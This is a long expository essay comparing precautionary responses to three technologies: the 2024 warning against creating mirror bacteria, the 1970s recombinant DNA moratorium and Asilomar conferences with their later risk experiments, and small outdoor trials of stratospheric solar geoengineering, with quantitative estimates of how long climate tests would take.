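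In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. Their policy article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), summarises a much longer technical report. The group included specialists in immunology, ecology, plant biology and synthetic biology. Some of them had long-term goals of creating mirror bacteria, and most were sceptical of the danger at first.

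Adamala and colleagues argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and that a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shape. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep multiplying, in people and in many other animals and plants. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species with few predators. Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule this out, but they did not claim it would happen.

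Each part of the argument begins with something researchers have observed and goes beyond it.

| Part of the argument | What researchers know | What Adamala and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could make a mirror cell | Chemists can make some large mirror-image molecules, and work on synthetic cells is advancing | The remaining obstacles are ones that research could overcome |
| It could live outside a laboratory | Many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which also occur in nature | Mirror versions would find enough of them |
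| It could cause disease | In experiments, mirror proteins resist the processing that immune cells depend on and do not reliably lead to antibodies | A whole mirror bacterium would escape well enough to cause lethal infections |
| It could spread | Predators and viruses keep ordinary bacteria in check, and many of them depend on handedness | Freedom from these enemies could outweigh the disadvantage of finding less usable food |

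The inference about disease is probably the largest, because a bacterium contains thousands of kinds of molecules and the experiments used single proteins. Researchers can test this inference further without creating the hazard by studying how the immune system responds to more mirror molecules, which partly avoids the demonstration dilemma. Adamala and colleagues encourage such studies on the condition that nobody makes a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. If immune cells responded strongly to many mirror molecules, the warning would be much weaker.

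Adamala and colleagues thought that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take large investments. Two of them later estimated 10 to 30 years in the online magazine Think Global Health. Forecasts about research are often wrong, as Brown and Duguid's examples show, but the recommendation does not depend much on the date, because it is easier to agree not to start a project than to stop one that is nearly finished. They wanted to act at Collingridge's early stage, when control is easy but knowledge is poor.

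They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Until then, they said, research with that aim should not be permitted, and funders should say they will not pay for it. They also wanted controls on a few of the last steps toward making a living mirror cell, and asked governments to consider monitoring sales of some materials. They recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine or on most work with synthetic cells.

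Adamala and colleagues argued against allowing even mirror bacteria designed not to survive outside the laboratory, because such safeguards can fail through evolution or human error, and accidents happen in high-security laboratories too. A safe strain would also make it easier for someone else to produce an unsafe one. They did not think drugs and resistant crops would be enough either, because these might protect some people and farms, but nobody could protect every wild plant and animal.

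This reverses the burden of proof, as the Wingspread statement did, but only for one narrow activity. Manson's objection is also weak here, because it is hard to see how a ban could cause a catastrophe. Mirror bacteria could help to manufacture certain drugs, but chemists can make the same molecules in other ways.

### Objections and the response so far

Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and asked for arguments they had not considered. Some doubts are biological. A mirror bacterium would be no hardier than the ordinary strain it was based on, and much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. Even ordinary bacteria usually fail to establish themselves in a new environment. Some of the body's defences, such as stomach acid, also do not depend on handedness. These points make a global disaster less likely but are less reassuring about a smaller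 one. Adamala and colleagues argue that even a mirror bacterium with few hosts and few suitable habitats could do irreversible harm.

Others thought it was too early to restrict work on something so distant. This objection is weak against a ban on mirror bacteria alone, since hardly anyone would have to change their plans. It would be strong against a ban on all mirror-image chemistry, which has uses now. Mirror-image molecules resist the body's normal processes of breakdown, so drugs made from them might last longer. It is harder to decide how far short of a living cell the restrictions should begin. They need to begin early enough that nobody could quickly get from permitted work to a living cell, but not so early that they obstruct useful chemistry.

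Several of the scientists planned meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore to examine the findings and discuss how to respond. That year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The committee advises governments but cannot bind them, so its recommendation matters mainly if funders and national regulators act on it.

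### Why the two warnings fared differently

The fear about both grey goo and mirror bacteria is that they would escape the natural enemies that limit ordinary life and copy themselves, spreading faster than anyone could respond. Nanotechnologists mostly treated grey goo as an embarrassment, but many of the biologists best placed to make a mirror bacterium signed the warning against making one.

Part of the difference is who gave the warning. Joy was a computer scientist, and Drexler's designs were far from anything that working chemists did. Smalley, the most prominent chemist in the dispute, said the machines were impossible. When the people who know a field best deny that a hazard could exist, outsiders have little reason to restrict the field. With mirror bacteria, the experts who gave the warning included people who were giving up an ambition of their own. They are more credible because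 they had a reason to hope the danger was not real, but they could still be wrong, and the group had chosen its own members.

The two studies also started from different amounts of evidence. Freitas knew how much carbon the biosphere contains and how fast the Earth radiates heat, but no working assembler existed to measure. He took all his figures for its size, speed and efficiency from other designs. Adamala and colleagues could start from real bacteria, which already copy themselves, survive outdoors and kill people. They had to ask what would change if the molecules were reversed, and chemists had already tested this for some of them.

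People would also have had to give up more to heed the warning about nanotechnology than the one about mirror bacteria. Joy wanted them to abandon whole fields of research, and nanotechnology was attracting large amounts of public money. Someone who wanted to protect that money had a reason to dismiss the danger altogether, as Drexler accused Smalley of doing. Giving up mirror bacteria would mean losing very little, since almost all the useful work involves molecules that are not alive.

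But proposing a narrow ban is not enough to get a warning taken seriously. In 2000 Freitas had proposed a ban on foraging replicators alone, which would have restricted even less research. It attracted little attention, probably because no laboratory was close to building a replicator and most chemists doubted that one ever would be. Some scientists had already begun working toward mirror bacteria, so a moratorium had actual work to stop.

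## Contained experiments: recombinant DNA

Nobody can test a mirror bacterium, because nobody has made one. But the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s could already join DNA from different species, so they could make something close to the organism they feared and study it in a sealed laboratory. Even so, about eight years passed between the first objection to an experiment and the first published results of a direct test, and by then the American government had begun to relax its rules.

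### Berg's postponed experiment

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University were preparing to insert bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus, to see whether the virus could carry them into animal cells. They also planned to put the hybrid DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Donald Fredrickson (1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan in June and telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for most of the controversy.

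Pollack could describe how the harm might happen. A laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which might multiply in the gut, spread to other people and expose them all to the genes of a tumour virus. Each step seemed possible, but nobody had observed the whole sequence. Berg consulted other scientists and decided that autumn to postpone putting the hybrid into bacteria. His group joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube in 1972 and went no further.

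People had already been exposed to SV40 because manufacturers had grown early polio vaccines in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained the virus. In January 1973, about 100 scientists reviewed the evidence on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They found no sign of a change in cancer rates among several million people who had received the vaccine, though they thought a fuller study was needed. This finding made SV40 itself less alarming, but it was a poor guide to what would happen if gut bacteria carried the virus's DNA for years.

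Some scientists at that meeting already thought the caution was excessive. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale University, who warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer. He thought people who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

### From the Gordon Conference to the moratorium

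Berg's method was laborious, so few laboratories could have copied it. That changed when researchers found an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA at a specific sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut by the enzyme will join, whatever species they come from. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal scientific meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen had used the enzyme to join two plasmids. Plasmids are small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another, and each of these two made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic.

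Two of the listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, the participants discussed them for about half an hour and voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, drafted the letter, which *Science* published that September. In it they warned that scientists might create hybrid plasmids or viruses whose biological activity nobody could predict, and asked the academy to study the problem and recommend action.

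The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee in April 1974. In July, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where the bacteria did not already have these traits
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

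The committee also asked scientists to "carefully weigh" any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria. It asked the NIH to set up an advisory body and write guidelines, and called for an international conference early in 1975. The moratorium would last until people had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

The committee had no evidence that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone, so it relied on what was known about the ingredients. *E. coli* lives in people and exchanges genes with other gut bacteria, and some of the viruses cause tumours in animals. It also kept the list short, partly so that other scientists would accept it. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that everyone observed the moratorium, including people who disagreed with it.

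Some scientists disagreed strongly. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of intestinal infection, called the committee's statement pompous. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped some of his own work and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether the work should resume. Three groups presented reports, one each on plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms. The group on higher organisms described three ways a transferred gene could do harm. It might make bacteria produce something toxic, make them more infectious or able to live in new places, or enter the cells of a plant or animal and alter them.

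Nobody had measured how likely any of this was, and the restrictions the scientists were considering would have covered the experiments that could measure it. This was a form of the demonstration dilemma. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who took part, later asked how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, promoted a partial solution that he and others called biological containment. Besides building better laboratories, researchers would use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the lab. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer carrier.

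Most members of the virus group thought the existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. But Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with natural hybrids of SV40, filed a minority report. He wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers to be developed. The next day the group issued a new statement endorsing both kinds of containment for experiments that put viral or animal DNA into bacteria.

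On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would want a say, and described the lawsuits that might follow an accident. The organisers spent the rest of the night drafting a statement. The participants approved it the next day, with only four or five votes against, including those of Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium seven months earlier. The statement allowed the work to resume with safeguards, but some experiments would still have to wait.

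The vote may overstate how much people agreed. Grace reports a complaint, based on interviews with Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere intimidated people. The scientists who knew enough to judge the danger also wanted to do the experiments. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack thought he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had affected his work.

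### Matching containment to risk

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that the conference agreed on two principles: researchers should plan containment as part of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it issued in 1976 and made a condition of its funding. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment.

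| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The practices of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | A laboratory that draws air inward, so that it does not leak out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that researchers reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain considered harmless, with approved plasmids or viruses |
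| EK2 and EK3 | Strains of K-12 altered to make survival outside much less likely, with test results to show it |

The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a combination of the two and banned others. At Asilomar, the group on higher organisms had put "shotgun" experiments in its highest class. In these, researchers cut up all of an animal's DNA and insert the pieces into bacteria without knowing what each piece contains. The group considered mammals the most suspect source because their DNA was more likely to include viruses that infect people.

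Two barriers, like two safety arguments, give much more protection if they fail independently. But carelessness could make both fail, since a researcher who spills a culture might also have used the wrong strain.

In 1976, nobody had the data to calculate how much protection a given combination would provide. The committee ranked experiments by how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans and by what was known about the viruses involved. This is a reasonable way to order risks, but it doesn't show how large they are, since the ranking could be correct even if every experiment were harmless.

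### What the organisers left out

The organisers of the 1975 conference excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from discussion. Both worried the public, and Grace thinks they may have added to the general concern that brought the scientists together. Berg and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later said the meeting had succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised this restriction because it meant the meeting considered only the experiments that the participants themselves wanted to do.

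One of the working groups did warn about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries had begun signing in 1972, had already settled the matter. The Soviet Union had signed it but went on to run a large secret weapons programme. Altering human embryos was not yet possible, and scientists discussed it at separate meetings four decades later.

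These exclusions limit what the conference can show about precaution. Containment addresses accidents but does not stop someone who wants to release a dangerous organism. That person could simply use a hardier strain instead of one designed to die outside the laboratory.

### Polyoma virus in mice

The most direct test of the original fear used polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours in them but is not known to cause disease in people. Researchers could therefore try something close to Berg's postponed experiment without making a human pathogen, unlike some later research that gave dangerous viruses new abilities. They still needed the strictest level of containment, P4, which was not available for several years. In its own chronology, NIAID, the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, dates the first P4 laboratory for recombinant DNA research to 1978, at Fort Detrick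 in Maryland.

The results appeared in two 1979 papers in *Science*, one by Israel and colleagues and the other by Chan and colleagues. The researchers cloned the complete DNA of polyoma virus in *E. coli*, using plasmids in one set of experiments and a virus that infects bacteria in the other. They then gave the cloned material to mice, by injection and by mouth, and looked for infection.

Material containing a single copy of the viral DNA never infected a mouse. When the researchers injected material containing two copies joined end to end, it caused some infections, but it was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself. It caused none when given by mouth, the most likely way for a laboratory worker to take in escaped bacteria.

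The difference between one copy and two has a plausible explanation. The DNA of polyoma virus is a closed loop, which researchers have to cut open to insert into a plasmid. With one copy, a mouse cell would have to cut the viral DNA out at exactly the right places and close the loop again to make a working virus. With two copies in a row, matching sequences in the copies can exchange places and release one complete loop, which cells do fairly easily.

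The results were good evidence against one version of the fear. Laboratories already grew polyoma virus, often with few precautions, and its DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus. People who accepted the risk of working with the virus had little reason to reject work with its cloned DNA.

But an infection test can detect only a working virus, and someone might also fear that gut bacteria would make a harmful protein from a single viral gene, even if the virus never reassembled. Research under the guidelines weakened this fear too. By 1977, biologists had found that the genes of higher organisms usually contain stretches that cells remove before making a protein. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so they usually cannot make the protein from an animal gene they acquire by accident. The genes of viruses that infect animals often contain such stretches too. This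 protects only against accidents, since researchers soon learned to prepare genes that bacteria could use and made human insulin with them.

### Wright's criticism

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, thought politics had shaped the evidence. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) traces the rise and fall of controls on genetic engineering in the United States and Britain. The chapter on risk assessment in her book *Molecular Politics* is titled "Defusing the Controversy". She argued that the science remained too uncertain to explain why governments dismantled the controls, and that the interests of leading researchers and industry explained more.

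Wright's most serious charge concerns the polyoma test. In an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists planned it. According to the transcript, the virologists knew that a hardy strain of bacteria that could infect the animals would make a better scientific test, but they preferred a weakened one. One of them said that using known pathogens would go "politically in the wrong direction", and another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The environmental writer Donella Meadows summarised Wright's findings in a column for Grist.

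The criticism of the choice of strain has merit, because weakened bacteria might have died in a mouse's gut before releasing any DNA. The failure to infect by mouth could therefore be due to the strain rather than to the cloned DNA. The injection results are better evidence, because the injected material did not have to survive digestion. Using a weakened strain also made scientific sense, because the guidelines required one for the riskier experiments and the test therefore resembled what researchers would do. That defence became weaker as the NIH relaxed the rules and let researchers use ordinary K-12.

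The column also claims that disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. This is wrong about the infections in mice, because *Science* published both papers, including the finding that double copies had caused infections. Meadows was summarising someone else's article, so the mistake may be hers rather than Wright's.

Meadows quotes officials at a 1979 NIH press conference, who described the research as "perfectly safe", and a *New York Times* report that the risks were considerably less than people had feared. The newspaper's wording fits the papers well, but "perfectly safe" overstates their findings, because the researchers had found a form of cloned DNA that could infect an animal, however rarely. The evidence therefore supports Wright's claim that politics influenced the design of the test and the way officials described it, but not the claim that they hid the result.

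### How long a disabled strain survives

Biological containment also needed testing. Curtiss had spent much of the moratorium and its aftermath building a strain called χ1776. It needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, and bile in the gut was meant to kill it. In a study published in *Science* in 1980, volunteers swallowed the strain, and after 24 hours researchers could no longer find it in the volunteers' stools.

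When the bacteria carried a plasmid, however, they lasted four days. The strain was made to carry plasmids, so the longer figure is the relevant one. Four days is still too short for the bacteria to settle in the gut permanently, but it gives them more time to pass DNA to other bacteria. The designers had disabled the strain based on what they knew about its needs and had not foreseen that the plasmid would help it survive.

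Grace concludes that the disabled strains were less safe than people had believed but would still have given some protection. As with the collider calculations, the estimate of safety depended on a model that left something out. Here researchers could find the error by feeding the strain to people, because they had good reason to think the strain itself was harmless.

### Relaxing the rules

The NIH began to relax the guidelines without waiting for either experiment. In June 1977, experts on infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Laboratories had been growing K-12 since the 1920s. A bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic, and an experiment usually added at most one gene to the thousands K-12 already had. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague had presented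 evidence that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson thought the participants had too little time to absorb such points.

Others argued more generally from natural selection, which the Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* said the public debate had ignored. To spread, a new organism must compete with organisms that evolution has already adapted to their surroundings. Grace attributes similar reasoning to the microbiologist Bernard Davis. Such competition makes most laboratory organisms unlikely to spread, but the argument is weaker for some of the experiments that Berg's committee had singled out, because a gene for antibiotic resistance is an advantage wherever people use the antibiotic.

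Meanwhile, politicians were considering their own rules. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted work at the P3 and P4 levels at Harvard and MIT for six months and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

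In December 1978, the NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. It also created a procedure for further changes, and over the next few years it revised the guidelines about every three months. By 1983, it had exempted many more experiments. Talbot says that NIH-funded risk experiments contributed to the changes, but the polyoma papers and the feeding study appeared too late to explain the first changes.

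The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of any procedure for revising the rules may have mattered more than their strictness. Without such a procedure, any proposal to relax the 1976 guidelines could look like an attempt to break them. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by two or three years at most. Fredrickson thought the early restrictions had also made it harder to find out what the risks were.

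This case supports Randall's view that a precaution needs less evidence to justify it if it allows more evidence to be gathered. The moratorium stopped two types of experiment and left most of biology alone, and the guidelines then allowed work that showed which restrictions were unnecessary. The case also shows the danger of applying this rule carelessly, because a ban on the experiments that would measure a hazard can last indefinitely.

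### Was the worry reasonable?

In her assessment of Asilomar, Grace concludes that the dangers it set out to avert were "close to non-existent". The record since the conference supports her. By 1983, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. The early years are weaker evidence, because containment might have prevented accidents, but a great deal of later work was done with few precautions. Accidental harm from ordinary recombinant DNA research must be very rare, if it occurs at all.

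The scientists may still have been right to worry in 1974. Even a small chance of a spreading cancer could justify a pause of a few months. Grace reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She knows of no strong argument for safety that they clearly should have seen, and tentatively sides with the majority who thought the concern worth acting on. Walters also thinks caution was prudent given what people knew.

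The critics can reasonably reply that specialists in infectious disease already knew a good deal about what makes bacteria dangerous, but most of the people leading the debate were molecular biologists. When Anderson asked the members of the plasmid group at Asilomar how many had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics, they admitted they had little such experience. Some of the reassurance that came from Falmouth in 1977 might have been available two years earlier if the organisers had invited more of these specialists.

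Whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger is harder to judge. Grace imagines that an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and that better procedures halve the rate. This would halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism would destroy civilisation. To prevent an irreversible catastrophe, scientists would have to make escapes extremely rare or stop the experiment, and it is unclear whether those at Asilomar would have agreed to stop a large part of their own field.

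Grace also asked how far ahead the conference had looked, and found almost no concern with distant risks. Baltimore told her that participants had spent little time on dangers more than about five years away. They were discussing experiments they could do as soon as they got home. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will restrain themselves when a hazard seems close, but much weaker evidence that they would do so for a technology decades away.

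The new rules had one benefit whether or not the danger was real. Molecular biology had attracted chemists and physicists with little training in handling microbes, and they learned safer habits by following the rules. Berg later counted this among the most important results.

### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary and discuss newer technologies. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, described three rival memories of the original conference. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an attempt by an elite to avoid regulation. There is evidence for each view.

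Participants in the meeting spent three months writing recommendations, which they called entreaties, rather than ending it with a joint statement or a vote. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) reports that 27 met the threshold for publication, which was endorsement by at least 10% of attendees. A published entreaty may therefore have lacked majority support, whereas almost everyone at the 1975 conference approved its statement.

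This time the organisers included weapons. One entreaty condemns the development, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. Others concern artificial intelligence in biology, where controls on information have already proved fragile. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had added the missing data and put the new version online.

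Mirror bacteria were also on the agenda. *Spineless Again*, a newsletter from Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter oversight of virus research, describes broad agreement that research on biological weapons and mirror life should have firm limits. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who had warned against mirror bacteria two months earlier, took part. According to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), she pointed out that researchers in 1975 were combining the properties of existing organisms, while her work could in principle build something that does not exist in nature.

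Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, doubted that anyone could repeat the success of 1975. Very few people could do the experiments then, but the tools are now cheap and widespread. Despite the wider invitation list, the French monitoring group Inf'OGM complained that the meeting was again a closed event for selected participants, many of whom worked on the technologies under discussion.

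Containment has become a less complete answer because some engineered organisms are now meant to live outside the laboratory. Farmers already use engineered nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres in the United States, and researchers are considering microbes that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. Strains that die outside the laboratory would be useless for these purposes. Participants discussed "environmental safety levels" modelled on the laboratory ones, but Cernea Clark reports that they talked more about who should take part in deciding than about where to set the levels.

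## Small outdoor trials: solar geoengineering

Biologists could test altered bacteria in sealed rooms, but nobody can test the cooling of a planet that way. Researchers studying whether reflecting sunlight could safely cool the Earth have to rely on computer models, volcanic eruptions and small outdoor trials. By most estimates, the best-known trials would have been physically harmless, but opposition stopped several of them.

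### How the cooling would work

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where it would turn into tiny droplets that reflect a little sunlight. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) says such particles typically stay up for 12 to 18 months, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing them. *We can safely experiment with reflecting sunlight away from Earth. Here’s how*, an opinion article from e-mc2.gr in favour of experiments, estimates that offsetting 1°C of warming would take about 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray fine sea salt into low clouds to make them whiter.

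Climate models consistently show that injection would lower the average temperature. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) reports that nearly every region in these models also ends up closer to its past climate than it would with warming alone. But the models differ widely on regional rainfall and damage to the ozone layer. Some simulations show weaker summer monsoons in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people.

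Stopping solar geoengineering suddenly could be worse than never starting. The particles would fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide would remain, so the warming that the particles had offset would arrive within years instead of decades. This rapid warming, which researchers call termination shock, would be severe if the cooling had been both long and strong, and mild otherwise.

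Many people also fear that governments will cut emissions less if they expect a cheap remedy, a problem known as moral hazard. That expectation alone could have this effect, even if nobody ever released any sulfur.

### Pinatubo as a natural analogue

In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed droplets of sulfuric acid. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C the following year and then warmed again as the droplets fell out. The eruption is the best evidence that stratospheric sulfur cools the Earth. It also thinned the ozone layer, and the Asian monsoon of 1992 was much weaker than usual.

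A single eruption is still a poor model for decades of injection. The cloud disappeared before the oceans could cool fully, so maintaining it would lower temperatures further. Continued injection would also add sulfur to air that already contained droplets. Theory suggests that much of this sulfur would make the existing droplets larger, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight. More sulfur would then be needed for the same cooling.

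Estimates based on the Pinatubo eruption probably overstate how much steady solar geoengineering would affect rainfall. Land cools faster than the sea when sunlight suddenly weakens, and monsoons depend on the temperature difference between them. *Can we test geoengineering?* (MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues, 2011) compared rapid and gradual dimming in a climate model. When sunlight varied over two years, Indian rainfall could change about seven times as much per degree of global temperature change as it did under slow, sustained dimming. A drought after an eruption is therefore weak evidence that steady aerosol injection would cause one as severe.

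Aircraft would also leave narrow trails of concentrated gas, unlike a volcano's huge cloud. According to Reflective, a San Francisco non-profit that funds research on injection, existing models cannot reliably reproduce even the particles observed after eruptions.

### Could anyone test the climate's response?

In 2010, the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test stratospheric geoengineering without carrying it out at full scale. They said that a release into clean air cannot reproduce how droplets grow in an existing cloud, and that natural variation in temperature and rainfall would hide the effects of a small injection. Scientists could not detect any effect on the climate from eruptions in 2008 and 2009 that each released about 1.5 to 2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide.

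They thought a useful test would take about a decade of strong cooling, which might disrupt harvests. Stopping would also be hard, because of termination shock and because the companies and workers involved would lobby to continue. This is a milder form of the demonstration dilemma, since the most convincing test would involve cooling the whole planet.

MacMynowski and colleagues set out to check this claim with numbers. They pictured a test that repeatedly strengthened and weakened the dimming over a few years, so that its effects would stand out from gradual warming. They then calculated the likely error in the measured response:

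σ = 1 / (s × u × √N)

Here σ is the error as a fraction of the response, u is the strength of the dimming in watts per square metre, and N is the length of the test in years. The signal-to-noise ratio s is the response to one watt per square metre of dimming divided by the natural variation in the measured quantity. Because the error falls with the square root of the test's length, halving the dimming requires a test four times as long to reach the same error.

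At 1 watt per square metre, about a quarter of the dimming needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, their values of s give these times:

| What people measure | s | Years for an error of 50% | Years for an error of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

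A test well below full strength could still provide useful information by ruling out some extreme possibilities, contrary to the 2010 argument. After ten years at 0.4 watts, scientists could be 90% confident that their estimate of the climate's response to forcing as strong as that of doubled carbon dioxide was no more than 1.5°C too low.

But even 0.4 watts would be a large intervention, and MacMynowski and colleagues accepted that "sub-scale deployment" would describe it accurately. A much smaller one wouldn't be practical because, by the formula, measuring the global temperature response to within 25% at a thousandth of a watt would take about 23 million years.

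Their test would also be too short to reveal slow changes, such as those in ocean circulation, so scientists would still need models to predict the long-term response. MacMynowski and colleagues represented geoengineering in their model simply as reduced sunlight, so their results don't address Robock's point about growing droplets. In most places, even detecting a change in local temperature would take more than 50 years at 1 watt. If a drought struck a country during the test, neither its government nor the people running the test could easily prove whether the test had caused it.

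Later work on detection reached a similar result. In the University of Reading thesis *Geoengineering*, Lo modelled injections of 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, roughly equivalent to a Pinatubo eruption every four years. With one statistical method, the global cooling was detectable within ten years in 35 of 44 comparisons. That would be fast enough to help people monitor a deployment, but they would have to decide whether to begin one before they had a result.

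### What ten tonnes could show

A small trial can show how particles behave, because they form and collide over short distances. O'Loughlin and Visioni defend such trials only as a way of improving climate models. They point out that no small experiment can resolve most of the large uncertainties, including what would happen to the monsoons.

In September 2026, Reflective published a plan for this kind of research, which its chief executive describes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026). Existing models differ by about a factor of two on how much a given amount of sulfur would cool the planet, and about 40% of that difference comes from how the resulting droplets form and grow.

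An aircraft would release about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in the stratosphere. Another aircraft and several balloons would then sample the trail for two to four weeks. Samples from the first week would show how new droplets form, and later samples would show how they collide and merge. The release would change the temperature by at most a hundred-thousandth of a degree, and it would be less than 2% of what the world's aircraft emit in a day.

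Gruener estimates that this first phase of outdoor work could reduce the uncertainty about cooling by about 25%. Nobody has yet tried the experiment, and the estimate comes from an organisation that wants it to happen. But the estimate is modest, since even perfect knowledge of the droplets would remove less than half of the spread in the models' results.

In the next phase, researchers would make a larger and longer release to see how winds carry the particles around the world. They would begin "monitored cooling" only after that, raising the dose slowly and comparing the results with predictions. Gruener thinks it would take at least ten years and $370 million to reach a well-informed decision about whether to start. This part of Robock's argument still holds, because even under this plan nobody would measure the climate's response until the cooling had begun.

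### The 2010 decision and its exception

In October 2010, the member governments of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision often called a moratorium on geoengineering. The Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text, which cites the precautionary approach and invites governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and the risks have been properly considered.

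The decision exempts "small scale scientific research studies" in a controlled setting if they are needed to gather specific data and their effects are thoroughly assessed first. This fits Randall's view that a precaution is easier to justify when it allows people to learn more. But the governments did not define "small". *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a British parliamentary briefing from POST, describes small experiments as releasing between a kilogram and a tonne, and intermediate ones as releasing up to 1,000 tonnes. Reflective calls its 10-tonne release small, but it would be intermediate on the briefing's scale.

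The exception may also be too narrow for the moratorium to end as intended. If an adequate scientific basis includes measurements of how rainfall responds, no small study can provide it. Governments would then have to accept the remaining uncertainty, allow a much larger test, or keep the moratorium indefinitely.

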